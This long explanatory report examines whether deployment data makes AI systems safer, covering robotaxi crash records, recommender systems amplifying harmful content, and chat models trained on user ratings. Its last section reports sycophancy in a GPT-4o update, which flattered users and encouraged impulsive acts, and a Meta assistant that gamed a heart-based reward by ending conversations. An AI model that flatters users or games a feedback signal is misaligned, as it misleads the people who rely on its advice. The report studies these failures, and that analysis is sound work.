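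Four other federal investigations of FSD and its predecessor, Autopilot, were open in May 2026. One concerns cars that ran red lights or turned into oncoming traffic. It began in October 2025 with 58 reports, 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). Another, on fog, sun glare and other conditions that reduce visibility, started with four crashes in 2024 and had grown to at least nine incidents, one of them fatal. A third concerns whether a 2023 update succeeded in keeping Autopilot drivers attentive.

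In October, NHTSA also began assessing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists no crashes, and the agency has not yet decided whether to grant the petition.

These faults are more dangerous than unexpected braking, but they also differ from it in other ways. An open investigation doesn't prove that a fault has persisted at the same rate. NHTSA doesn't require companies to submit their mileage, so the number of red-light failures per million miles, for example, is unknown. Without mileage, nobody can calculate a comparable driverless crash rate for each company, by city and software version, or check whether it fell faster where a company had more data.

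### What else differs between Tesla and Waymo

Even perfect crash rates would leave several explanations for Waymo's stronger driverless record.

- **Sensors.** Tesla relies on cameras. Waymo also uses radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and argues in Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that cameras alone aren't enough.
- **Maps and area.** Waymo maps each city in detail before carrying passengers, while Tesla's customers use FSD almost anywhere. Musk has dismissed local mapping as fragile, but former staff told Reuters that Tesla filmed and labelled its Austin zone extensively before the launch.
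- **Other safeguards.** Waymo tests its cars heavily in simulation and has a separate system on board that checks each planned manoeuvre.
- **Human supervision.** An attentive driver prevents crashes that FSD would have caused, and an inattentive or reckless one adds others. In July 2026, investigators confirmed that the driver in a fatal Tesla crash had overridden FSD, as Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, reported.
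- **Caution.** Google began its project in 2009, and Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public in 2020. Tesla began removing its monitors seven months after its robotaxi service opened.

The comparison counts against the simplest version of Tesla's argument. Tesla still had to prepare its first robotaxi zone street by street, even after billions of supervised miles. But the comparison can't show that those miles were useless, since Tesla's cars might have been worse without them.

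### How driving models improve with more data

Waymo's researchers studied the effect of data more directly in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025). They trained 84 models to predict how road users, including Waymo's own car, would move over the next 11 seconds, varying the size of the models and the amount of training. They then had a series of the models drive in simulation.

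Prediction error and simulated driving failures both fell in a regular way as the computing used for training increased. Prediction error followed a power law, with a floor that more computing doesn't remove. With ten times as much computing, the best results came from a model about 4.3 times as large, trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. Driving models also needed far more data for their size than language models do. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest this is partly because uncommon kinds of driving take more data to learn, which supports Tesla's emphasis on scale.

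The study can't show whether severe failures became rarer. It counted a 30-second simulated scene as a failure if the model caused a collision or travelled much more or less of the route than the human driver had. A model could therefore improve its score by hesitating less, without avoiding any more collisions. The researchers chose varied and interesting scenes for the test, but the total failure count doesn't separate rare situations from ordinary ones, or a fatal collision from a minor one.

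The training data also fit poorly with the deploy-to-learn claim. They came from 5.6 million miles driven by Waymo's safety drivers, and the researchers deliberately left out all miles the cars drove themselves. The study is good evidence that more examples of skilled driving produce a better model, but Waymo could have collected those examples without carrying a passenger in a driverless car.

### The companies that are missing

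Comparing Tesla with Waymo also leaves out companies that stopped after a severe crash. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her, discarding her earlier path each time. Uber hadn't designed it to expect pedestrians outside crossings. The NTSB also blamed the safety driver, who was looking at a phone, and Uber's weak safety culture. Uber suspended its tests, resumed them on a small scale, and agreed to sell the programme in 2020.

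Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had driven roughly 5 million driverless miles by autumn 2023, not far behind Waymo's 7.1 million. That October in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The car stopped, but its software misread the collision as a side impact, so the car then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise met regulators the next day and tried to show them the full video. A poor internet connection disrupted it, and the staff didn't mention the dragging, according to a review by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise had hired. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging. California suspended its driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In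 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis that December. Cruise had changed the software to prevent a repeat, but it never returned to driverless service, so the fix was never tested in real use.

If companies shut down after a severe crash, comparing only the survivors can make data look more useful than it is. Suppose ten companies have equally dangerous cars that average one severe crash every 5 million miles, and each company shuts down after its first. About four would reach 5 million miles, all without a severe crash. Those four would have the most data and the best safety records, even if none of them had learned anything from it.

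Luck of this kind can't explain Waymo's whole record. At that rate, its cars would have had about 54 severe crashes in 271 million miles, but they have had about three that caused a serious injury or death. Still, Waymo's success is a poor guide to what happens when a company releases cars to learn from the road, because Uber and Cruise expected to learn that way too.

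## Has usage data made recommender systems less harmful?

Recommender systems have far more usage data than any fleet of cars. YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Twitter (now X) record nearly everything their users click, watch and share, and use that data to decide what to show next. If having a lot of deployment data were enough to make a system safer, these services should have become safer years ago.

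This harm is harder to count than crashes. A video about extreme dieting may badly hurt a few viewers and have no effect on most. Companies and researchers therefore usually measure the share of views or recommendations that go to harmful material. Few of those views seriously hurt anyone, so a falling share is only indirect evidence that fewer people are getting hurt.

### How a recommender learns from clicks

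A typical recommender first narrows millions of items to a few hundred candidates that resemble what the user or similar users have watched. For each candidate, a model predicts the probability of each of several actions by the user, such as clicking, watching to the end, commenting or sharing. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and shows the items with the highest scores. It then records what the user does, and engineers retrain the model on those records.

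In April 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and staying on a tweet for two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). YouTube says its recommender uses signals including clicks, viewing time, likes and survey answers, as well as "responsibility" signals that lower the ranking of some videos.

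Usage data can show how likely a user is to comment on a post, but people have to decide how many likes a comment is worth. Companies test different weights in experiments, but they also choose the measure of success, often time spent or return visits. Both measures are proxies, as are the ratings used to train chat models.

Each ranking also shapes the data for the next one, because the records contain reactions only to items the system showed. A video that did well gets more views and more data, but a video that nobody saw has no reactions that could raise its ranking.

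Suppose 2 per cent of the views on a video service go to harmful videos. People engage with 15 per cent of the harmful videos they see and 10 per cent of the others. In each round of learning, the service divides its recommendations in proportion to the engagement each kind received in the last round. The ratio of harmful to other views then grows by half every round.

| Rounds of learning | Share of views that are harmful | Engagements per 1,000 views |
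|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 101.0 |
| 1 | 3.0% | 101.5 |
| 3 | 6.4% | 103.2 |
| 5 | 13.4% | 106.7 |

After five rounds, engagement has risen about 6 per cent and views of harmful content have risen nearly sevenfold. Staff who tracked only engagement would think the service was getting slightly better.

Suppose that reviewers label the harmful videos and the service halves their allocation in every round. The harmful share falls to about 0.5 per cent after five rounds instead of rising to 13.4 per cent. Engagement is 6 per cent lower than it would be without the penalty, so the company has a reason to hesitate before applying it.

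Real recommenders are more complicated, and the result depends on harmful items being more engaging than the rest. If they were less engaging, the same loop would gradually recommend them less. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said that extreme content does attract more engagement, while Neal Mohan, then YouTube's product chief, denied that this was true on YouTube. *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* (Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid, 2020) cites both men and sides with Zuckerberg.

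### YouTube's borderline videos

In January 2019, YouTube (2019) said it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples included phony miracle cures and claims that the earth is flat. The change affected less than 1 per cent of the content on YouTube. People could still find these videos by searching, and YouTube could still recommend them to the channels' subscribers.

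By December, YouTube had made more than 30 changes. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reported that Americans' watch time for these videos had fallen by an average of 70 per cent between January and four weeks in September and October 2019. This counts only watch time that came from recommendations of channels the viewer didn't subscribe to. YouTube didn't publish the underlying totals, so nobody outside the company could check the figure.

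Faddoul and colleagues had been collecting their own data since October 2018. Every day for 15 months, they took the newest video from each of more than 1,000 news and information channels and recorded the first 20 videos that YouTube recommended watching next. They then used a text classifier to estimate how many of the most recommended videos promoted conspiracy theories.

The conspiratorial share of recommendations peaked at almost 10 per cent in late 2018 and briefly fell to 3 per cent in early June 2019. This drop broadly supports YouTube's account. But recommendations beside popular videos reach more people, and when the researchers gave those more weight, the share began rising again after May 2019. By February 2020, the weighted share was only 40 per cent lower than when YouTube announced the change.

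The 40 per cent figure measures recommendations and the 70 per cent figure measures watch time, over different dates and with different definitions, so the two don't contradict each other. Both start near the peak of what Faddoul and colleagues call a conspiracy boom, so some of the fall might have happened anyway.

YouTube seems to have dealt with conspiratorial recommendations largely channel by channel. The share of these recommendations that came from ten channels fell from more than 20 per cent to under 0.5 per cent, while the share from five others rose from under 0.5 per cent to 25 per cent. YouTube had fixed the kinds of failure that it and its critics were watching. The researchers found few recommendations about the flat earth, miracle cures or 9/11, the three topics YouTube had named, but many about QAnon, a political conspiracy theory that the FBI had linked to a risk of violence.

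Some of the rebound may be measurement error. The five rising channels include Fox News and the Science Channel, and about half of the classifier's rating depended on viewers' comments. A mainstream documentary about the pyramids can attract comments about aliens, which could cause the classifier to mislabel it. The researchers corrected for the classifier's average error rate, but that correction would be too small if errors became more common as recommendations shifted towards mainstream channels.

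They offer three explanations for the rebound. Video makers may have learned to evade the system, YouTube may have been automating work that people had done by hand, or it may have relaxed its criteria because engagement fell. Driverless cars hardly face the first problem, since objects such as utility poles don't adapt to the system. Video makers also have money at stake. *Conspiracy Brokers* (2022) found that conspiracy videos carried ads at only 16 per cent of the rate of mainstream videos, partly because YouTube had withdrawn advertising from some of them. It also found that their makers earned money elsewhere, for example through donation links.

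### Later audits of YouTube

Faddoul and colleagues studied recommendations to a viewer with no history. In a 2020 audit cited in *YouNICon* (2023), Hussein, Juneja and Mitra gave test accounts a viewing history and found that watching misinformation could lead YouTube to recommend more of it. Vaccine videos were an exception, and YouTube had already singled out vaccines for special treatment.

Haroon and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 automated accounts to imitate users with different politics. As the accounts followed recommendations, a growing share of the recommendations came from channels the researchers classed as problematic, especially for accounts on the far right, but that share never exceeded 2.5 per cent. The researchers found no meaningful rise in how ideologically extreme the recommendations were.

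A harder problem is working out what people would have watched without the recommender. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) studied this using "counterfactual bots". Several bots replayed a real person's viewing history. One then kept copying that person's choices, while the others followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. On average, the bots following recommendations watched less partisan material than the real person had, and the difference was largest for the heaviest partisan viewers. When a bot with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside each video lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos.

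These results are strong evidence against the idea that YouTube's recommender was still driving most people towards extremes. They can't show whether it did so before 2019, because the bots tested the system only after the changes. The changes may have fixed the problem, or it may never have been as large as critics thought.

### What produced the improvement

There is fairly good evidence that YouTube improved after January 2019, but clicks and watch time didn't produce that improvement. YouTube had been collecting that data for years while it recommended harmful videos. By its own account, it asked outside evaluators to judge videos against published guidelines, with up to nine opinions on each video and specialists such as doctors for some topics. It then trained models on those judgments and applied them to hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day.

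Faddoul and colleagues called the choice of what to demote "a question of policy more than technology", and noted that YouTube acted under growing pressure from legislators and the public. People had to decide what counted as a problem before usage data could help. YouTube then needed the data to learn which borderline videos viewers were reaching through recommendations and whether its changes reduced that viewing.

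The share of YouTube views that go to videos breaking its rules, which the company calls the violative view rate, has also fallen. YouTube (2021) put it at 0.16 to 0.18 per cent, more than 70 per cent lower than in the same quarter of 2017, which implies a rate of over 0.5 per cent then. The company credited its investment in people and in machine learning. By 2021, automated systems were detecting 94 per cent of the violating content, and YouTube removed 75 per cent before it had ten views.

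The fall in the share of YouTube views that go to violating videos is probably the clearest long-run improvement in any recommender's record, and it came from training on real uploads that reviewers had labelled. But a falling share doesn't show whether people watched fewer violating videos in total. The measure also mostly reflects how quickly YouTube removes videos, so it is little evidence of whether the recommender itself learned to avoid harm.

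### What prevalence figures measure

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes a similar measure called prevalence, an estimate of the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. Its best-known improvement was in hate speech on Facebook, which it estimates fell from 10 or 11 in every 10,000 views in the third quarter of 2020 to about 3 a year later.

The recent figures in Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) have gone both up and down. Meta says prevalence in most other categories stayed about the same.

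| Type of content | Period | Change in prevalence | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent or graphic, Facebook | Late 2025 | 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted its detection technology |
| Nudity and sexual activity, Instagram | Late 2025 | 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% | Changed how reviewers label samples |
| Nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | Q4 2025 to Q2 2026 | 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% | Used language models to close gaps in enforcement |
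| Violent or graphic, Facebook | Q4 2025 to Q2 2026 | 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |
| Violent or graphic, Instagram | Q4 2025 to Q2 2026 | 0.09–0.10% to 0.14–0.15% | Real-world events |

By mid-2026, violent content on Facebook was back to about its level of the previous autumn. The fall in nudity may be a real gain from better detection, but the rise in nudity on Instagram apparently came only from a change in measurement. Such changes are a recurring problem. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributed a rise in violent content to better-trained reviewers. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), as quoted in The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*, gave much the same reason for several increases. If better training makes reviewers find more violations, the earlier figures were too low.

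Meta also said in March 2026 that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence, just as it was deploying more advanced AI to enforce its rules. This could make the figures more consistent. But if the models that measure prevalence miss the same kinds of violations as the models that enforce the rules, those posts will stay online and won't be counted.

The rules matter even more than the reviewers, because both measures count only what the company currently prohibits. Google's *Transparency Report* says the violative view rate will rise if YouTube bans something new. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* reports that a stricter gambling policy slightly raised the rate in 2025. Loosening a rule would improve the figures even if YouTube removed no videos.

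YouTube and Meta have loosened several content rules. In June 2023, YouTube stopped removing false claims that fraud had decided the 2020 American presidential election. In January 2025, Meta said it would allow more speech and make fewer enforcement mistakes. By August, it had cut those mistakes by more than 75 per cent in the United States, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Social Media Today pointed out that Meta was also taking less action against hateful content and dangerous organisations. In March 2026, Meta said it would remove QAnon content only when it came with signs of a threat.

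These decisions are defensible, since wrongly deleting a post also does harm. But they show that the gains from earlier policies weren't permanent, because a company can keep its data and expertise and still choose to use them less.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's 2018 ranking change was well intended but optimised for the wrong signal. That January, Zuckerberg announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", partly because research suggested that passively watching videos was worse for people than talking to friends. Facebook needed something it could count, so it chose reactions, comments and shares.

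In 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents that described how Facebook scored posts. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare earned five, and a substantial comment could earn 30. Because arguments produce a lot of comments, posts that started them could score highly. Facebook's researchers found that misinformation and hostile or violent posts were unusually common among reshares, and political parties in Europe told the company that the new ranking had pushed them towards more negative campaigning.

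Usage data helped Facebook find the fault. In 2019, its data scientists confirmed that posts attracting many "angry" reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news, the Washington Post reported from the same documents. Facebook had begun counting an angry reaction as five likes in 2017. It reduced that weight in stages, reaching zero in September 2020. People then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook didn't fall.

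This is the example from Facebook's record that best supports the deploy-to-learn claim, because staff used the data to find a fault, fixed it, and measured an improvement. But Facebook's own choice of weights had caused the harm, and the company spent three years removing it. In 2020 Facebook reduced the role of predicted reshares for political and health posts, but according to the Journal, Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend that change if it meant a material loss of interactions.

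### Comparing learned feeds with chronological ones

A chronological feed shows the newest posts from the accounts a user follows and does not learn from clicks. Comparing it with an engagement-ranked feed is therefore a fairly direct test of the effect of that learning.

Milli and colleagues made this comparison on Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that the ranking algorithm would have shown, and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. The participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from. The table gives the differences between the feeds, measured in standard deviations (SD), which describe how much ratings typically vary. A difference of 0.2 SD is usually considered small and 0.5 moderate.

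| Participants' ratings | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 SD |

Twitter's own experiments found that ranking tweets by engagement made people spend more time on the service. So the ranking had learned which political tweets people would react to, but people wanted those tweets slightly less than the newest ones.

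Asking people what they want is only a partial remedy. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same tweets by users' stated preferences, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but mostly because the re-ranking removed tweets from the other political side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

The study covers only two weeks, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. It also measured feelings immediately after each tweet, and those feelings may not last.

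In the largest test of lasting effects, Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to switch random groups of Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months during the 2020 American election. The study had more than 20,000 participants on each platform. Those switched to the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook, they saw far fewer uncivil posts but over two-thirds more material from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes, including their dislike of the other party, didn't change significantly.

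So in this respect Facebook's learned feed was better than a chronological one, since it showed people less untrustworthy material. This can't be credited entirely to usage data, though. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election to suppress such material, so the experiment compared the chronological feed with an unusually careful version of the ranking.

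Milli and colleagues also note that the design, which changed the feed for only a small group, can't show how ranking affects what everybody posts. If politicians and publishers write angrier posts because the algorithm ranks such posts higher, people with chronological feeds see them too.

Newer experiments on X have found modest effects. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to re-rank the feeds of about 1,250 people for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Moving hostile political posts down warmed people's feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and moving them up cooled those feelings by a similar amount. Gauthier and colleagues (2026) assigned about 5,000 users to either X's chronological feed or its algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Those who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became somewhat more conservative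 on several current issues, but switching the other way had no comparable effect. One possible reason is that people follow new accounts while using the algorithmic feed and keep following them afterwards. If so, turning the algorithm off would be a poor test of its earlier effects.

### When the average falls and a few people see more

These figures are all averages, and a recommender that tailors its choices to each person can improve the average while making things much worse for a few people. A variation on the earlier example shows how.

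Harmful videos again start at 2 per cent of everyone's views, and users engage with 10 per cent of the other videos. This time, 99 per cent of users dislike the harmful videos and engage with only 5 per cent of them, while a vulnerable 1 per cent of users engage with 30 per cent. The service learns separately for each group.

| | Harmful share of views at the start | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
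| Most users (99%) | 2% | 0.3% |
| Vulnerable users (1%) | 2% | 36% |
| All users | 2% | 0.6% |

The company could truthfully announce that views of harmful content had fallen by 70 per cent, even though these views had become 18 times as common over the same period among the people most likely to be hurt.

The published figures don't rule out a small share of users seeing most of the harmful content. In mid-2026, about 0.145 per cent of views on Instagram went to violent or graphic content. Meta would report the same figure however those views were distributed among users. If they were spread evenly, someone who sees 300 posts a day would see about three violent or graphic posts a week. If they all went to 1 per cent of users, each of those users would see about 43 a day.

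Viewing of extreme material seems to be concentrated among a few people. Chen and colleagues (2023) tracked the browsing of about 1,200 Americans in 2020 and found that fewer than 2 per cent of them accounted for about four-fifths of the time spent on YouTube channels the researchers classed as "alternative", a category that included some gateways to extremism. Most of these viewers already subscribed to such channels or arrived through links on other websites, and YouTube rarely recommended the channels to people who didn't subscribe. The recommender was therefore probably not the main cause of the concentration.

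A low average also does not show how many people see something at least once. In the audit by Haroon and colleagues, problematic channels never made up more than 2.5 per cent of recommendations, but 36 per cent of the automated accounts encountered them.

The evidence about teenagers is more worrying. In October 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta study of 1,149 teenagers over the 2023–24 school year. For the 223 who said Instagram often made them feel bad about their bodies, 10.5 per cent of what they saw was material that Meta's researchers linked to eating disorders, compared with 3.3 per cent for the others. The researchers noted that the study couldn't establish cause, because unhappy teenagers may seek this material out. Even if they do, a recommender that learns from their interest would give them more of it. Most of the material broke no rule, so it would not have appeared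 in the prevalence figures.

A test of TikTok suggests that a recommender can quickly pick up a user's interest in body image or mental health. In 2022 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, opened accounts as 13-year-olds and paused on videos about these topics. One account received suicide content within three minutes. Accounts with usernames suggesting a worry about weight received 12 times as many videos about self-harm and suicide as the others. The test used only eight accounts and did not separate harmful videos from supportive ones, so it does not show how often TikTok recommends harmful videos to teenagers.

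### What Meta's own data showed in court

Two American trials in 2026 examined how much the companies knew. In Los Angeles, a jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who said she became addicted to their services as a child, and awarded her $6 million. The judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and both companies have appealed (Newsradio WFLA Orlando, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026).

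The New Mexico case produced a more detailed record. A jury imposed $375 million in penalties on Meta for misleading users, and a judge later ruled, in August, that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) quotes several internal documents on what Meta's systems recommended.

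In June 2019, Meta tested for inappropriate contact with children on Instagram and found that 26 per cent of the accounts the app recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers. The recommender had learned that people who follow children's accounts tend to follow more of them. In October 2020, a Meta employee wrote that the feature suggesting people a user may know was responsible for 80 per cent of the prohibited connections between adults and minors.

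Meta therefore had usage data in 2019 that exposed the danger. According to an August 2022 presentation, 18.3 per cent of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed signs of problematic use. A June 2023 presentation still acknowledged that teenagers had worse experiences than adults and that engagement played an especially large part in ranking what teenagers saw. The court also heard that the heaviest 1 per cent of New Mexico's teenage Facebook users spent at least 290 minutes a day on the platform.

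Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness, testified that Meta's prevalence reports measure its compliance with its own ability to detect problems, not how common those problems are. The judge agreed that the reports were not enough to tell teenagers and their parents about the risks.

These findings come from one trial court and rest on documents that the state's lawyers had an incentive to choose selectively. Meta's experts disputed that research has established that social media causes mental illness. Meta says the claims misrepresent its record and that it will appeal (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). But the internal figures on recommendations come from Meta's own tests and don't depend on the wider dispute about mental health.

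The judge also found that Meta had made "significant improvements" to its protections for adolescents during the lawsuit. Outside pressure seems to have led to some improvements that years of data hadn't, although Meta may have been planning them anyway.

Meta and its critics disagree about how well those protections work. In September 2025, a group of researchers and campaigners including Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who also testified in New Mexico, published tests of 47 of Instagram's safety tools for teenagers. They judged that eight worked as described, nine worked with limitations, and 30 were ineffective or no longer available. Meta said the report misrepresented its tools. The testers mostly checked whether a determined user could get past each tool, which helps find faults but doesn't measure how often ordinary teenagers come to harm.

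The court's order requires Meta to stop recommending teenagers' accounts to adults they aren't connected to. It does not change how Meta ranks content, because the judge thought the state's proposals were too vague and would probably conflict with free-speech protections and the federal law that shields platforms. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who testified for the state, had argued that the same data could help the algorithm achieve goals such as safety and well-being if Meta optimised it for them.

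The order also requires Meta to keep its data library open to researchers and lets university review boards, not Meta, decide who qualifies. With suitable data, researchers could work out how many teenagers see harmful posts dozens of times a week, and whether that number is falling.

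## Does training chat models on what users like make them safer?

Companies can train chat models on users' ratings, much as recommenders learn from clicks. This makes a model better at things users can judge for themselves, such as whether an answer follows their instructions. The evidence that it makes models safer is much weaker. In April 2025, training on user ratings helped make ChatGPT so flattering that OpenAI withdrew an update within days.

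### From customers' questions to customers' ratings

The method goes back to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI described in early 2022. OpenAI paid contractors to write good answers to some of the prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and to rank the model's answers to others. It then trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, it used reinforcement learning, in which the chat model tries out answers and learns from the reward model's scores. The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

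For InstructGPT, customers supplied the questions and contractors judged the answers by written guidelines. With thumbs-up data, customers also judge the answers. This is free for the company, and customers know better than any contractor what they wanted. But they may approve of a wrong answer, as the parent with the syrup did, or like an answer just because it agrees with them.

Few users rate responses, so developers also look for judgments in what users type next. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sorted users' messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. About 27 per cent of the messages repeated an earlier request with a correction, clarification or complaint, and only 1.25 per cent expressed satisfaction. *WildReward* (2026) also found that about 1 per cent of follow-ups were positive, and that some users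 complained when a model had correctly refused a sensitive request.

Developers usually add several weighted rewards together, much as recommenders score posts. Suppose a mother tells the medicines assistant that she wants to stop her son's antibiotics early without ringing the doctor. A candid answer that advises her to ring first scores 0.8 on the main reward and has a 40 per cent chance of a thumbs-up. An agreeable answer that says she knows her son best scores 0.6 and has an 80 per cent chance. If the developer multiplies the chance of a thumbs-up by a weight w and adds the result to the main reward, the agreeable answer gets the higher total once w exceeds 0.5.

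At a weight of 0.45, the candid answer still scores slightly higher. But if a new memory feature makes the agreeable answer more personal, and raises its chance of a thumbs-up to 90 per cent, the agreeable answer scores higher at that weight. Neither change alone would have caused the problem.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI believes that training on user ratings helped make GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, more sycophantic (inclined to tell people what they want to hear). On 24 April 2025 it began rolling out an update that made the model flatter people, endorse their doubts, feed their anger and encourage them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined changes to memory, fresher data and changes to the use of feedback, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had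 looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Engineers had made many versions of the update and kept a handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, giving different versions to different groups of users and comparing the results. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that a version staff called HH stood out. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

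OpenAI's offline tests, which don't involve users, also looked good, but none of its launch tests tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers on subjects such as suicide.

The warning came from people who had spent time talking to the model. Model Behavior, the team that looked after ChatGPT's tone, said that HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. OpenAI says some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told the Times, however, that Model Behavior had set up an internal chat channel to discuss sycophancy. On either account, OpenAI gave good metrics more weight than a few experts' impressions.

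The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and users complained immediately. One person mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI monitored early use over the weekend and decided by Sunday that the update was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began returning all users to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

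In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. It then changed its procedures so that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, can block a launch even when the A/B results look good. It also added sycophancy tests to the launch process, planned an early trial stage for volunteers, and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing.

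### What the release taught OpenAI

Defenders of iterative deployment can point out that within three days of the full release, OpenAI had found a fault that its tests had missed and begun to remove it. The new procedures should make a repeat less likely. OpenAI also says it learned how many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

But users had already tried HH in the A/B test, and their ratings and return visits favored it despite its fault. Similar ratings had helped to cause the fault, so they were poorly suited to detecting it. It was discovered largely because people described it in public. Those descriptions are also deployment data, but somebody has to read and interpret them.

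The fix was also incomplete. OpenAI restored a version from late March, which staff called GG, because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. GG was sycophantic too, as Altman acknowledged when he wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". In March, before HH was released, Altman and other leaders had received emails from people who believed that ChatGPT was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. OpenAI had therefore replaced a version that ordinary users ridiculed with one they tolerated, even though some people were already losing touch with reality.

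The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases can't show how often such crises occur. They also can't show how many ChatGPT caused, because many people in crisis would have been using it anyway.

OpenAI also still had an incentive to please users after the episode. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users found it cold. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

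### Meta trains a model to win hearts

OpenAI hasn't published how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a cleaner experiment that Meta ran on its own assistant, Meta AI. Users can put a heart on an answer, and about one answer in 1,000 gets one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million answers to predict which would receive a heart. They then trained three versions of a chat model, keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety the same and changing only the weight on that prediction, and gave each version at least a million prompts from real users.

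| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million answers | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | about 1,100 | 4% lower | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | 16% lower | 2.8% |

The training raised hearts by up to 28 per cent, as intended, with the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and companionship. It mostly made the model more cheerful. But users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model also learned to end conversations. With the largest weight, it sometimes said goodbye in every reply to a user who was still typing. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

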